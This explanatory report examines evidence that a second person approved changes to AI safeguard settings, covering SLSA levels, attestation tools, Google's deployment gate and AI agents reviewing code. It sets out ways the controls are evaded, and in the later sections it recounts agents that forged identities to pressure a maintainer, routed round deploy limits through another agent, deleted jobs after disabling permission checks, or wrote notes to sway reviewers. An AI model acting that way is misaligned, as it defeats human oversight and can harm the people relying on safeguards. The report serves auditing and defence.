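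### The four source levels

SLSA's *Source* requirements apply to a branch and to the code-hosting platform that protects it. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What it requires | What it adds for Alice's change to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | Her change is a separate commit with its own ID |
| 2 | A history nobody can rewrite, and signed evidence of each update | The evidence shows who updated the main branch and when |
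| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the company's own rules | The change passed whatever checks the company claims to enforce |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted persons | Somebody besides Alice agreed before the merge |

A company can reach Level 3 without any human review, for example by enforcing automated tests. An auditor who wants evidence of two-person control therefore has to ask for Level 4 and find out which branch it covers. The company's claim to a level covers only changes starting with the commit where the branch reached that level.

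### What Level 4 asks of Alice and Bob

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer can't be one of the two trusted persons the rule requires. Alice and Bob satisfy the rule if Alice uploads the change and Bob reviews it. If an outside contractor without that authority writes the change, two trusted persons have to review it. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but it doesn't require the reviewer to know anything about classifiers.

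The approval has to apply to the final revision. If Bob approves 0.60 and Alice then pushes 0.80, somebody has to review 0.80. SLSA's *Source* includes a stricter rule among its examples of additional controls, under which any modification after an expert's approval cancels all approvals and every required reviewer has to approve again. This would stop a colleague's old approval of 0.60 from counting towards the total, which GitHub's latest-push rule allows.

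An approval also applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository. If Bob approves 0.80 on a branch that only serves test traffic, Alice can't use that approval to move the change to the main branch. SLSA leaves the exact definition of a context to each project and allows well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

The rule on informed review requires the platform to show reviewers clearly what accepting the change will do. For text files, SLSA requires a readable comparison, but it doesn't require that Bob understand it. When he approves the line `internal_use: true`, the comparison is complete and correct, so the change can qualify for Level 4 even though it switches off the classifier. GitHub's April merge queue fault arguably broke this rule, because Erin's screen showed only an edit to the prompt, while the merge also loosened the threshold.

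A company may give a trusted robot a "perpetual exception" that lets it merge changes without two-person review, provided no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates software packages, and programs that move code between repositories.

That condition doesn't cover the robot's input. Suppose a robot copies the classifier's settings from a research repository that has no review rule. Alice changes the threshold there to 0.80 by herself, and the robot copies it into the production repository under its exception, without any change to the robot's code. A company can prevent this by excluding safeguard configuration from the exception or by requiring two-party review in the research repository as well.

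### Why the evidence has to date from the merge

SLSA requires the platform to create its evidence when the branch changes. When Carol switched off GitHub's review rule for three minutes, the proof lasted only as long as the audit log. A statement signed at 18:04 would have listed the rules that applied then, and the company could have kept it for as long as it liked.

The same case explains why a lapse restarts what SLSA calls continuity, the unbroken period during which a control has been active. If the company could ignore three minutes without the rule, it could say that it had required review since January, and the statement would hide the one merge an investigator needs to see. Under SLSA, any commit added while the control is off resets the count:

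```
commit 1   threshold 0.50, Bob approves         Level 4
commit 2   threshold 0.80, review rule off      below Level 4
commit 3   Dan's new prompt, Erin approves      Level 4 again; continuity restarts
```

Commit 3 can qualify for Level 4 because two people agreed to its prompt change, even though its files still contain Alice's 0.80, which nobody approved. SLSA lets a company re-establish a control from a new commit and makes no claims about the commits before it, although it also describes a summary as covering all the changes that contributed to a commit over its history, which might suggest that commit 3 should fail. Level 4 on the version in production therefore doesn't show that anyone approved the threshold, so an investigator should ask when continuity began and then look for the last commit that changed the threshold.

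SLSA allows an exception to continuity for removing content that the law or privacy rules don't permit the company to keep, but not for emergencies. It recommends that an administrator and at least one other trusted person take part in these removals.

### Detailed provenance and the summary

SLSA separates the evidence into two kinds of attestation. Source provenance records in detail how a commit came to be on a branch, who took part and which controls applied. The verification summary is a short signed statement of the level the commit reached.

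SLSA defines a common format only for the summary. Because GitHub, Gerrit and Subversion work so differently, each platform chooses its own format for source provenance and must document what its records mean. SLSA suggests a "code review" attestation but doesn't define its fields. A company can therefore comply with SLSA even if its provenance doesn't include Bob's name.

For Alice's merged commit, the summary would contain these main fields:

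| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `subject.digest` | The commit's ID, and optionally its tree hash | Required |
| `sourceRefs` | The main branch | Recommended |
| `resourceUri` | The address of the repository | Required |
| `verifier.id` | The system that checked the evidence | Required |
| `policy` | The address of the rules it applied, ideally with their hash | Required |
| `timeVerified` | 10:06 | Optional |
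| `verificationResult` | `PASSED` | Required |
| `verifiedLevels` | `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4` | Required |
| `inputAttestations` | Hashes of the evidence it used | Optional |

These fields don't show who wrote the change, who approved it or when, or what the reviewer saw. They also don't show whether two people agreed or a robot used its exception. They omit the date continuity began, although SLSA lists the length of continuity as a possible future addition.

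Some of this is deliberate: according to the full SLSA specification, a summary lets a producer keep the details of its process confidential while still showing that somebody checked them. An AI company could give a customer a summary without revealing its threshold or its employees' names. If the summary includes the optional hashes and a dispute arises later, the company can give the underlying evidence to an investigator, who can confirm that it is what the verifier used. Without the hashes, the company could provide different evidence, and the investigator couldn't tell from the summary.

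Under SLSA's *Source* guidance on verification, the reader of a summary first decides which verifiers to trust and up to what level. In one sample configuration, the reader trusts a platform only to Level 2, although the platform claims Level 3. The reader then compares the commit, repository, branch and level with the expected values, and can optionally examine the provenance itself. According to the specification, a summary gives no protection against a malicious insider who controls the verifier, so Carol shouldn't be running it.

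### Whether "Level 4" is a valid value

SLSA version 1.2 is inconsistent about how to write the result of a Level 4 check. Its source requirements list the permitted level values only up to `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3`, but its general description of the summary format gives `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4` as an example of a valid value. The omission looks like an editing error, since the requirements describe Level 4 at length.

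It has nevertheless affected software. pkg.go.dev's *slsa* (2025), a page on the Go programming language's package documentation site, shows that SLSA's own tool for GitHub defines a Level 4 value. Autogov, a tool from the consultancy Liatrio, follows the shorter list. According to pkg.go.dev's *source* (2026), it never reports a level above 3 and records two-party review in a separate property, `ORG_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED`.

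The two tools also count people differently. Autogov's property requires at least two distinct approvers other than the author. As documented, Alice's change with only Bob's approval wouldn't get the property, although SLSA accepts an author and one reviewer.

A deployment gate that requires `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4` will reject every summary from a tool that reports levels only up to 3. Lowering the requirement to Level 3 fixes that, but the gate will then admit changes that nobody reviewed.

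### Tools that issue these attestations for GitHub

GitHub's built-in artifact attestations record the repository, the commit and the workflow that built the software, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The attestations don't record whether anyone reviewed the change, so a company that wants evidence of approval has to add another tool.

The SLSA project's source-tool runs a GitHub workflow after each push to a protected branch. It stores the provenance and the summary in Git notes, which attach data to a commit without changing its ID, so anyone who can read the commit can read them. According to SLSA's description of how the tool meets the requirements, the provenance contains the account that made the push, the new and previous commits, the active controls and timestamps.

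For Level 4, source-tool checks five settings: whether GitHub requires a pull request, at least one approval, a code owner's review, and approval of the latest push, and whether it dismisses stale approvals. These are the right settings to check, but they only show what GitHub requires. The documentation mentions no check of whether Bob, or anyone else, approved this commit. If Carol is on the bypass list and merges Alice's change without approval, the settings don't change, and the commit could apparently still receive Level 4. SLSA suggests using the bypass list for legally required removals, and acknowledges that nothing technical stops people from using it for other purposes.

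The tool's pkg.go.dev page, *slsa-source-poc* (2025), which uses its earlier name, describes it as a proof of concept that people shouldn't rely on in production. Ecosyste.ms still listed it as a proof of concept in July 2026, when its developers were updating it.

Autogov's attestation does name the reviewers. According to pkg.go.dev's *predicate* (2026), it contains each approver's account, the time of the approval, the commit it refers to, and markers for stale approvals and bots. It also lists the time of the merge and who may bypass the rules. The developers had to invent the format because neither SLSA nor in-toto, the framework underlying SLSA's attestations, has a standard one for source review.

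Autogov describes the source of a finished build, so it may collect its evidence some time after the merge. It therefore checks GitHub's stored versions of each ruleset for any period when a rule was disabled or weakened. In Carol's case, it should find the version from 18:02. If GitHub refuses access to the history, or the history doesn't go back far enough, autogov treats continuity as unproven. Similarly, an empty bypass list counts as "nobody" only if the tool had permission to read the whole list.

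A third option is gittuf, which SLSA (2025) names as the verifier in a sample summary. For the first two tools and for a summary on its own, the five questions have these answers:

| Question | Summary alone | source-tool's provenance | autogov's review attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | No names | The account that pushed, no reviewer | Each approver's account |
| What exactly was approved? | The merged commit | The merged commit and the previous one | The merged commit and the one each reviewer approved |
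| Did approval come before production? | Only if it includes a time earlier than deployment | Time of the push, none for approval | Times of approval and merge, to compare with the deployment log |
| Which rule was in force? | The address of a policy, perhaps its hash | Controls active at the push | Review settings, bypass list and evidence of any lapse |
| Who could have altered the record? | Whoever controls the verifier | Whoever controls the signing workflow, or GitHub | The same |

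Autogov's record is the most useful of the three to an investigator, but its facts come from GitHub. If GitHub attached Bob's approval to a commit he never opened, autogov would copy that mistake into its record and sign the record.

### How Google's gate decides

This kind of evidence has more effect if a program blocks any change that lacks it from being deployed. Google (2019) described such a check, built mainly to stop a single employee from accessing users' data by deploying altered software. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the check works. Borg is the system that starts and supervises programs, called jobs, across Google's data centres.

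Every Borg service has a policy that specifies what code and configuration may run under the service's identity. By default the policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the running program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a defined location in Google's source repository. In Google's terms, somebody has "submitted" it.
- Somebody has submitted the configuration too, through the same review process as code.

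When an employee submits a job to Borg, Borg's central controller checks with the gate whether the job meets the policy. The gate relies on a signed certificate from the build system, which lists the program's sources and the hash of the built program. If the job passes, the controller issues the credentials the job needs to identify itself to other services. If it fails, Borg doesn't start it, even if the employee is otherwise allowed to deploy that service.

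The gate's evidence of review is indirect. Most of Google's code is in one repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. The gate checks that the code was submitted there, which Google writes "generally implies" a code review. Google does not describe the gate looking up Bob's approval of Alice's commit.

SLSA advises against this kind of reasoning. One of its principles is to require explicit attestations rather than infer security from a platform's configuration. Google's inference is more reliable than it would be elsewhere, because one repository with one review process is easier to guard than hundreds with different administrators. A company with many GitHub repositories would be relying on every administrator. If Carol switched the review rule off for three minutes, a gate that checked only whether the change was on the main branch would let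 it through.

### Which configuration the gate covers

The third requirement matters most for safeguard configuration. If Google's engineers set the threshold with a command-line option such as `--block_threshold=0.80`, Alice couldn't change it at deployment without review. Changes to the gate's policy are code changes that somebody has to review too, so an investigator can use the policy's history to find out which rule applied on a given day.

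But the gate acts only when a job starts, and many services read some of their settings while running, from a database or a system of live flags. If Alice changes the threshold there, no new job starts, so the gate doesn't check her change. Google's description covers configuration supplied at deployment and doesn't explain how Google controls live settings. An AI company that kept its system prompt in a database could install a similar gate and still have an incident like xAI's in May 2025 if somebody edited the live prompt directly.

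Google also allows weaker policies for services without access to sensitive data, which may have to meet only the first requirement or may turn off the deployment check. This makes sense for protecting users' data, but a company that copied the rule for its safeguards would need a different test for which services can have a weaker policy. A job that only distributes the classifier's thresholds may never handle a user's message, yet it determines which outputs the classifier blocks.

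Google also makes an exception for machine-learning code. It says that the code's iterative development doesn't suit human review before deployment, and that Google uses other controls instead, which it doesn't describe. This exception could matter for a classifier, because retraining can change what gets blocked, just as changing the threshold can. If a retrained model scores an output 0.45 instead of 0.65, the service stops blocking that output even though the threshold is still 0.50.

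### Blocking and monitoring

Google's gate has two modes. Deploy-time enforcement blocks a job that breaks the policy. Continuous validation, which other systems call audit mode, checks jobs at least once a day after they have started. It notifies the service's owners about any jobs that don't comply but doesn't stop those jobs.

The second mode, monitoring, catches cases that deploy-time enforcement can't. A job may comply when it starts but fall short later because the owners tightened the policy. In rare cases, Google also lets a service with an adequate justification opt out of deploy-time enforcement, leaving only monitoring.

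Two-person control is much weaker under monitoring alone than under enforcement. Enforcement keeps Alice's unapproved 0.80 from ever reaching a user. Under monitoring alone, it could run for most of a day before anyone is notified, and longer if the owners are slow to act. The notice goes to the service's owners, and Alice may be one of them, so it may not reach anyone independent. An auditor who learns that a company has a deployment gate should ask for which services it blocks unapproved changes and for which it only reports them.

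### Proving that approval came first

Suppose Alice's company uses GitHub, packages its configuration into a container image (a bundle of files that a server runs as a unit), and has a gate that requires Level 4. Bob approves 0.80 and everything works:

| Time | Event | Record | Identifiers in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Bob approves | Review entry | Commit P |
| 10:05 | GitHub squash-merges the change | Merge event, source provenance | Pull request, commit M |
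| 10:06 | The verifier issues its summary | Summary attestation | Commit M |
| 10:07 to 10:11 | The company builds the image | Build provenance | Commit M, image D |
| 10:15 | The gate admits the image | Gate log | Image D |
| 10:16 | The first production machine runs it | Deployment log | Image D |

The times that answer the question are 10:00 and 10:16. On their own they prove little, because Bob's approval could be for one change and the deployment for another. The records in between connect them. The investigator has to show that P and M contain the same change, that the company built D from M, and that production ran D:

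P → M → D and time(Bob approved P) < time(production first ran D)

She can establish part of the order without trusting any clock. M's ID is a hash of its contents, so nobody can write it into a build record before M exists, and the build record must be later than the commit. For the same reason, the gate's decision on D must come after the build. But Bob's approval refers to P and could have come after the merge. To show that it came before, she needs either the timestamps or a signed record, made at the merge, that includes his approval.

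The two times come from different systems, whose clocks may be slightly wrong. With 16 minutes between approval and production, an error of a few seconds makes no difference. If they were three seconds apart, she would have to find out how closely the company synchronises its clocks.

If a trustworthy verifier dated its summary 10:06 and the deployment was at 10:16, a customer who has only the summary can tell that two people agreed before the change reached production, without learning who they were. But the date is optional, and it records when the verifier made its check. A summary dated the next day could rest on an approval that Bob gave after the change went live, unless the verifier used evidence from the merge. Build provenance has a similar weakness, because SLSA also makes the build's start and finish times optional.

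The gate's log also can't prove that the new threshold first applied to users at 10:16, because it has no entry for a file that somebody copied to a server by hand. The investigator needs records from the production machines, such as the hash of the settings each one loaded and the time it loaded them.

The rewind attack that gittuf blocks in the repository is also possible at deployment. Alice could redeploy an image from before the team tightened the threshold. Two people approved that image's source, so a gate that checks only for source review will admit it. None of the three default requirements that Google lists would prevent this, although Google restricts who can deploy each service. Banning the redeployment of old versions would be impractical, because companies need to return to them quickly when a new version fails. A company could instead require a second person to approve any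 return to a version with weaker safeguards.

### Emergency releases

At two in the morning, a fault makes the classifier score harmless answers at around 0.90, and the service blocks nearly everything. Alice is on call and Bob is asleep. She wants to raise the threshold to 0.95 until somebody can repair the classifier.

At Google, an engineer in this position can override the gate with an emergency flag but must submit a justification. The gate then logs the job details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. It also notifies the team that owns the service and Google's central security team. Google calls the procedure a last resort. Engineers can also use it when the gate fails and blocks a legitimate deployment.

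The flag lets one person put a change into production alone, so two-person control no longer prevents unapproved changes and the company relies on someone reading the notice. Sending the notice to a central team helps, because Alice's colleagues may share her view of the emergency or may have asked for the change.

Google's description contains no separate step in which somebody approves an emergency release afterwards. The daily check does create some pressure, since it looks for jobs that engineers deployed this way and notifies the owners. Under the default policy, the team can make the service compliant again by putting the new threshold through normal review and redeploying it, or by going back to a reviewed version. In Alice's case the records might look like this:

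```
02:10  Alice deploys 0.95 with the emergency flag   snapshot E, her justification
02:11  Security and the owning team get a notice
09:30  Bob reviews snapshot E and her justification
10:20  Bob approves a pull request restoring 0.50   the classifier now works again
10:40  The gate admits the reviewed version
```

Bob makes two decisions. At 09:30 he judges whether Alice was right to release 0.95, and at 10:20 he approves what will run from then on. A company should record both, because otherwise a team can restore the old value and close the incident without anyone having examined the release. Bob's 09:30 review should name snapshot E and give the actual time of the review. It can establish that Alice acted reasonably, but no later signature can change the fact that the service ran on one person's decision for eight and a half hours.

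Under SLSA, late approval can't raise a commit to Level 4, because both people have to agree before the change enters the protected branch. If the company handles the emergency by deploying a snapshot without merging it, the main branch keeps its continuity of review, and the exception appears in the gate's log. If Carol instead disables the review rule so that Alice can merge, continuity restarts with the next commit made under the rule.

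An investigator should compare the emergency log with the company's incident reports. Alice's justification should match an outage that other people noticed, and the release should have ended soon after the outage. If a team uses the flag every week, or an emergency threshold is still in effect a month later, the team has found a way to release changes without a second person's approval. Google doesn't publish how often its engineers use the flag.

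## AI systems as authors and reviewers

SLSA's Level 4 requires two people to agree on a change. At Anthropic, Claude writes about 80% of the code that the company merges, according to its deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Tom's Hardware puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. AI agents also review changes at Anthropic and approve some of them, so an investigator who finds an author and an approver on a change can't assume that either is a person.

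### Anthropic's rules for sensitive repositories

In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its review rules for repositories that contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and security infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some changes need additional reviews, every commit must carry a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own critical code. Claude helps people review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. It also speeds up re-review when someone makes a minor update to an approved pull request.

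If Bob approves Alice's threshold of 0.60 and she then pushes 0.80, only one character changes, and most people would call the update minor. Anthropic doesn't define "minor" or explain who decides after Claude re-reviews an update. If Claude only points out what has changed, Bob can quickly approve again, knowing what he is approving. If Claude's verdict is enough, no second person has approved the number that goes live, and the change falls short of SLSA's Level 4.

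Anthropic has a stricter procedure for access to model weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This procedure produces good evidence of approval, but Anthropic doesn't describe using it for code changes.

The purpose of the code rules was to defend against supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software or build systems that the company relies on. Anthropic left "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, a group it defines to include anyone who can request access to systems that process model weights. Its classifiers are language models, so an engineer who deploys them could well belong to that group. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do.

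### Risk tiers and automated approvals

Clinton writes that once most of Anthropic's developers were running several agents at a time, human code review limited how fast the team could move. Anthropic now sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Elsewhere, several agents review every new pull request, each looking for one narrow kind of problem, and an automated approval can be enough.

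Anthropic logs every approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new review agent starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where it posts comments for humans to approve until the team trusts it. The team also tries to get malicious changes past the agent.

The company had already loosened an earlier step in a similar way. Before a project starts, Claude assesses the design for security problems. If it rates the risk low enough, the team can approve its own project without agreement from anyone outside the team.

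Automated review also appears in Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk. The contents page of Anthropic's first Risk Report (February 2026) lists "pull-request monitoring" among its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the August report covers automated review of infrastructure code changes before they merge. That is the right time for the check, but a change that passes it may still have involved only one person.

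Neither Clinton nor the May 2025 report places safeguard configuration in a tier that requires human approval. A classifier threshold might count as truly critical code or sit in a repository with security infrastructure, but it might also sit in an ordinary settings file next to button colours. The flag that kept Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off contractor traffic was one setting with a harmless-looking label. A quick risk rating would probably put a change to such a setting in a low tier.

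An auditor should therefore ask for the list of tiers and compare it with the files that production reads its safeguard settings from. She should also ask who can edit the list. If an agent can approve changes to the tiers, Alice can move the threshold file into a lower tier and then raise the threshold, without another person seeing either change. The review agents' instructions need the same protection.

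### One employee and an AI author

Suppose Alice no longer edits the file herself:

```
09:00  Alice asks a coding agent to make the classifier block fewer medical answers
09:04  The agent opens a pull request    0.50 -> 0.80
09:06  Alice approves
09:07  The change merges
```

The pull request shows one account as author and another as approver. If Alice didn't choose 0.80, then she checked the agent's work, which resembles an ordinary review. But she could have told the agent which number to write, so there may be only one person behind the change.

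The agent might refuse Alice's request or suggest 0.60, which gives some protection against a careless mistake. It gives much less protection against a determined employee, because Alice can reword the request or start a new session with no record of the first attempt, whereas Bob would remember her asking the day before.

Counting the people who made a decision gives a clearer picture than counting accounts:

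| Who asked for the change | Who wrote it | Who approved it | People who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | Bob | 2 |
| Alice | Coding agent | Bob | 2 |
| Alice | Coding agent | Alice | 1 |
| Alice | Coding agent | Review agent | 1 |
| Nobody; an alert started the agent | Coding agent | Bob | 1 |
| Nobody; an alert started the agent | Coding agent | Review agent | 0 |

In the fifth row, Bob is a real reviewer who had no part in writing the change, yet he is the only person who decided anything. At Anthropic, when an alert fires, Claude looks for the cause and sometimes writes a code fix, so changes can start without anyone asking for them.

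SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, which settles most of these cases. If Alice submits the agent's work as her own proposal, she is one trusted person and Bob, who reviews it, is the other. If the agent submits the change from its own account, the closest rule is for authors who lack authority to propose changes, and it requires two trusted persons to review the change. Alice can be one of them, but she has to read the result, because requesting the change doesn't count as reviewing it. Without a second person, the change could qualify only under the exception for trusted robots.

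GitHub's rule against approving one's own pull request is based on the account that opened it, so Alice can approve a change she prompted an agent to write if the agent opened the pull request from its own account. Requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push doesn't stop her either, because the agent pushed last. Even a rule that ignores approvals from contributors may count hers if she contributed only a prompt.

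When GitHub launched its own coding agent in May 2025, it closed this gap by preventing the person who asks the agent for a pull request from approving it. If Alice asks, Bob has to approve, which gives the same two people as SLSA's rule when Alice is the proposer. But GitHub excludes Alice because she made the request, whereas SLSA requires two authorised humans to agree. If an alert starts the agent, there is no requester to exclude, so Bob's approval alone would satisfy a rule that requires one approval. A company that connects another agent to GitHub also has to make sure that the requester's approval doesn't count.

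### The case for AI review

Human reviewers miss a lot, and Clinton points out that security bugs regularly ship in software that people have reviewed. An agent can examine every change at any hour, and it can open files that the author didn't touch. For the line `internal_use: true`, it could search for every program that reads the flag, find the one that skips the classifier, and report it in a comment before Bob decides.

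Anthropic's figures partly support this. The company gained confidence in its agents' findings by making them write a proof that each finding is valid, and as it did, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

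The rise to 54% shows that authors get more feedback. It doesn't show how many harmful changes the agents approve, which is what matters if an agent's approval replaces a person's. The other figure comes closer to measuring that, and it implies that about two thirds of those bugs would have got through. The true share caught could be lower than a third. The review agents can draw on a memory of past incidents, so if they had access to the reports of these incidents, the test was easier than real work. Clinton doesn't describe how the team made the estimate.

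He also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. That is good evidence that faster review needn't make a service less reliable. But downtime is a poor measure for safeguards, because raising Alice's threshold to 0.80 wouldn't cause any downtime.

The human sample is supposed to catch what the agents miss. How well it does so depends on its size, which Clinton doesn't give. Suppose agents wrongly approve five harmful changes in a month and people check a random 5% of all automated approvals. The chance that they see at least one of the five is:

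1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Sampling risky-looking changes more often makes a harmful change more likely to be caught if it looks risky, but less likely if it looks trivial. A company could check every automated approval of a change to safeguard configuration, since there are unlikely to be many. Even then, a check after deployment comes too late to count as the second person's approval.

### Shared blind spots

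Clinton argues that several narrow agents work better than one general reviewer because they "do not share biases and blindspots". If one agent makes a mistake or an attacker compromises it, another can catch the problem.

How much this helps depends on whether the agents fail on different changes. Suppose each of three agents misses one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same change one time in a thousand:

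0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that half of each agent's misses come from a kind of change that none of them can recognise, perhaps because the danger lies in a file that none of them opens. These make up 5% of harmful changes and get past all three agents every time. The combined miss rate is then about 5%, which is 50 times higher than if the agents' misses were independent. Adding a fourth agent that misses the same changes would make almost no difference.

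Giving the writing and review agents separate instructions and separate context (the text a model is given) probably removes some shared mistakes. For example, an agent that looks only for leaked passwords won't get distracted by a formatting problem. But Claude is now Anthropic's main reviewer as well as its main author. If two agents run on the same model, anything the model learned wrongly in training affects both. Anthropic also writes its security guidelines into files that Claude follows when it writes code. If the review agents use the same guidelines, any danger the guidelines omit is missing from the instructions for both writing and review.

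Human reviewers share blind spots too. Bob and Erin may have had the same training and both believe that "internal use" means employees only. A company can still ask someone from another team or profession to review the change, and that difference in perspective is harder to get by giving one model a different prompt.

The author can also influence the reviewer. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to training tasks whose prompts did include one. This shows that a model can learn to write for whoever is judging its work, though it isn't evidence that Claude misleads Anthropic's review agents. A reviewer agent reads the comments along with the code, so a reassuring note beside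 `block_threshold: 0.80` could affect its verdict. A company could have the agent review the change both with and without its comments and description, then compare the verdicts.

Tests that don't depend on anyone's judgement are another protection. Anthropic tests rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data". Alice's company could similarly test that every output to an outside user passes through the classifier. That test would fail when she switches on the internal-use flag for contractors, whatever Bob or the agents thought of the change.

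### Approval without reading

Requiring a human to approve every change doesn't guarantee that the human looks at it. According to Clinton, Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose Bob used to spend four hours a week reviewing ten changes, or 24 minutes on each. If he now gets eight times as many changes of the same size in the same four hours, he has three minutes for each. He will probably start relying on the agent's summary, and he may eventually approve changes without reading even that.

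GitHub's record would look the same whether or not Bob read the change, because it doesn't show how long he had the comparison open or whether he scrolled to the end. Bob still accepts what Ryabitsev called a binding responsibility, but if he didn't read the change, his approval gives an investigator no more assurance about the threshold than the agent's summary did.

People can also wrongly dismiss a correct warning from an automated system. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, and staff decide whether each warning is justified. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

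These were training environments, not pull requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it happened or whether the reviewers were hurried. Still, many companies propose the same arrangement for code, with an AI raising concerns and a person making the decision. A record of Bob's approval should therefore include any warnings he dismissed and why. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether Bob approved the change against advice.

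For the few changes that affect safeguards, a company can ask the reviewer to describe the change. Bob might have to type the new value and state whether the service will block more or less. An agent could draft that for him as well, so it wouldn't prove that he looked at the change. But it would catch a tired reviewer who thinks 0.80 is the stricter setting, and it would record how he understood the change.

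### Accounts that are not separate people

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent had internet access and some safety filters were off. The agent created fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve its malicious code, but a human maintainer refused.

The agent failed because a person made the decision. If a company's software counts approvals by account and lets agents hold several accounts, an agent could approve its own change from another account without having to persuade anybody.

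The same can happen without any deception. At Anthropic, the agent that investigates alerts can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push the fix, because that agent could write code. A human review step stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a company has to limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, and not rely on the agent's instructions. Without the human step, the records would have shown what looked like a division of labour, with one agent diagnosing the fault and another supplying the fix, even though no person had decided anything.

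An agent may also act through an employee's account. If Bob lets his AI assistant use a browser where he is logged in to GitHub, the assistant can press "Approve" and GitHub will record the approval as Bob's. Signing doesn't necessarily prevent this. If Bob's gittuf key is stored on the computer where the assistant runs, the assistant may be able to make a valid signature with it.

Clinton's partial answer is to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. An agent's actions then don't appear under Bob's name, provided employees don't lend agents their logins. For approvals that must come from a person, a company can also require Bob to touch a hardware key each time. The touch proves that somebody was at the keyboard, but not that they read the change.

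### Telling a human decision from an automated one

An approval record needs a field that identifies the approver as a person or a program. The company's login system should fill it in, because an agent or employee could type anything. The record also has to name whoever asked for the change, since an employee who directs an agent may not appear anywhere else. For a threshold change that an agent approved, it could look like this:

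```
change         main branch, from commit A to tree T80
requested by   Alice                   person
written by     coding agent 7          program; model version, session log
approved by    review agent 3          program; model version, instructions hash
time           10:20
reason         "Config value within permitted range"
rule           low-risk tier, version 12 of the tier list
deployed       10:31
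checked by     Bob                     person; two days later, hardware key
```

Alice was the only person who made a decision before 10:31. Bob did check the change, and he may have found that it was fine, but his check belongs in a separate entry with its own date. If the software added his name to the list of approvers, a later reader would think two people had approved the change before 10:31.

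The five questions require different details for the two kinds of decision:

| Question | Approval by a person | Approval by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | The person, with a login step that an agent can't complete | The agent's own identity, its model version and the person responsible for it |
| What exactly was approved? | The tree hash, and the comparison, summary and warnings on the reviewer's screen | The tree hash, and everything the agent read, including comments and past incidents |
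| Did approval come before production? | The time of the decision | The time of the decision, with any later human check as a separate entry |
| Which rule was in force? | The rule that required a person | The tier, the rule that allowed automated approval, and the agent's instructions at that time |
| Who could have altered the record? | Anyone who could edit the log or use the reviewer's login or key | The same for the agent's login, and anyone who could edit the log |

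The model generated the logged reason, so "within permitted range" may leave out what led to the approval. With the model version, instructions and inputs, an investigator can run the review again. Unlike a merge, which gives the same tree every time, an AI agent's review can come out differently on each run. If the agent approves the change in 19 of 20 runs, the original approval was typical of that agent. If it approves in only two, the investigator should check the log for earlier attempts, in case someone repeated the review until it passed.

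She also has to know that the text came from the model named in the record. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models process. Anthropic doesn't describe using this for code review, but a signed review would be harder to forge than a log entry.

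Anthropic already collects much of this. According to Clinton, every automated approval, tool call and message between agents goes to the company's central security log. The August 2026 Risk Report describes a case that such a log missed, and a post on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), recounts it. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. Clinton may be describing the log as it was later, or only the part of the company that writes software. An investigator who finds no agent activity behind a change should therefore check whether the log covered that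 employee and that machine on that day.

Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and by models. The goal was still open when Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026. The company doesn't list which activities it considers critical, so it is unclear whether the records will include the approval of a classifier threshold.

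## What external auditors test and what a clean result means

Outside auditors have long checked whether companies approve changes to their software. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, an accounting firm reports on a company's security controls to customers who can't inspect them. In an audit of financial-reporting controls, the firm tests whether investors can rely on the systems behind a listed company's accounts. Neither was designed for AI safeguards, and a company can pass both without an auditor looking at its classifier threshold.

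### What the standards require

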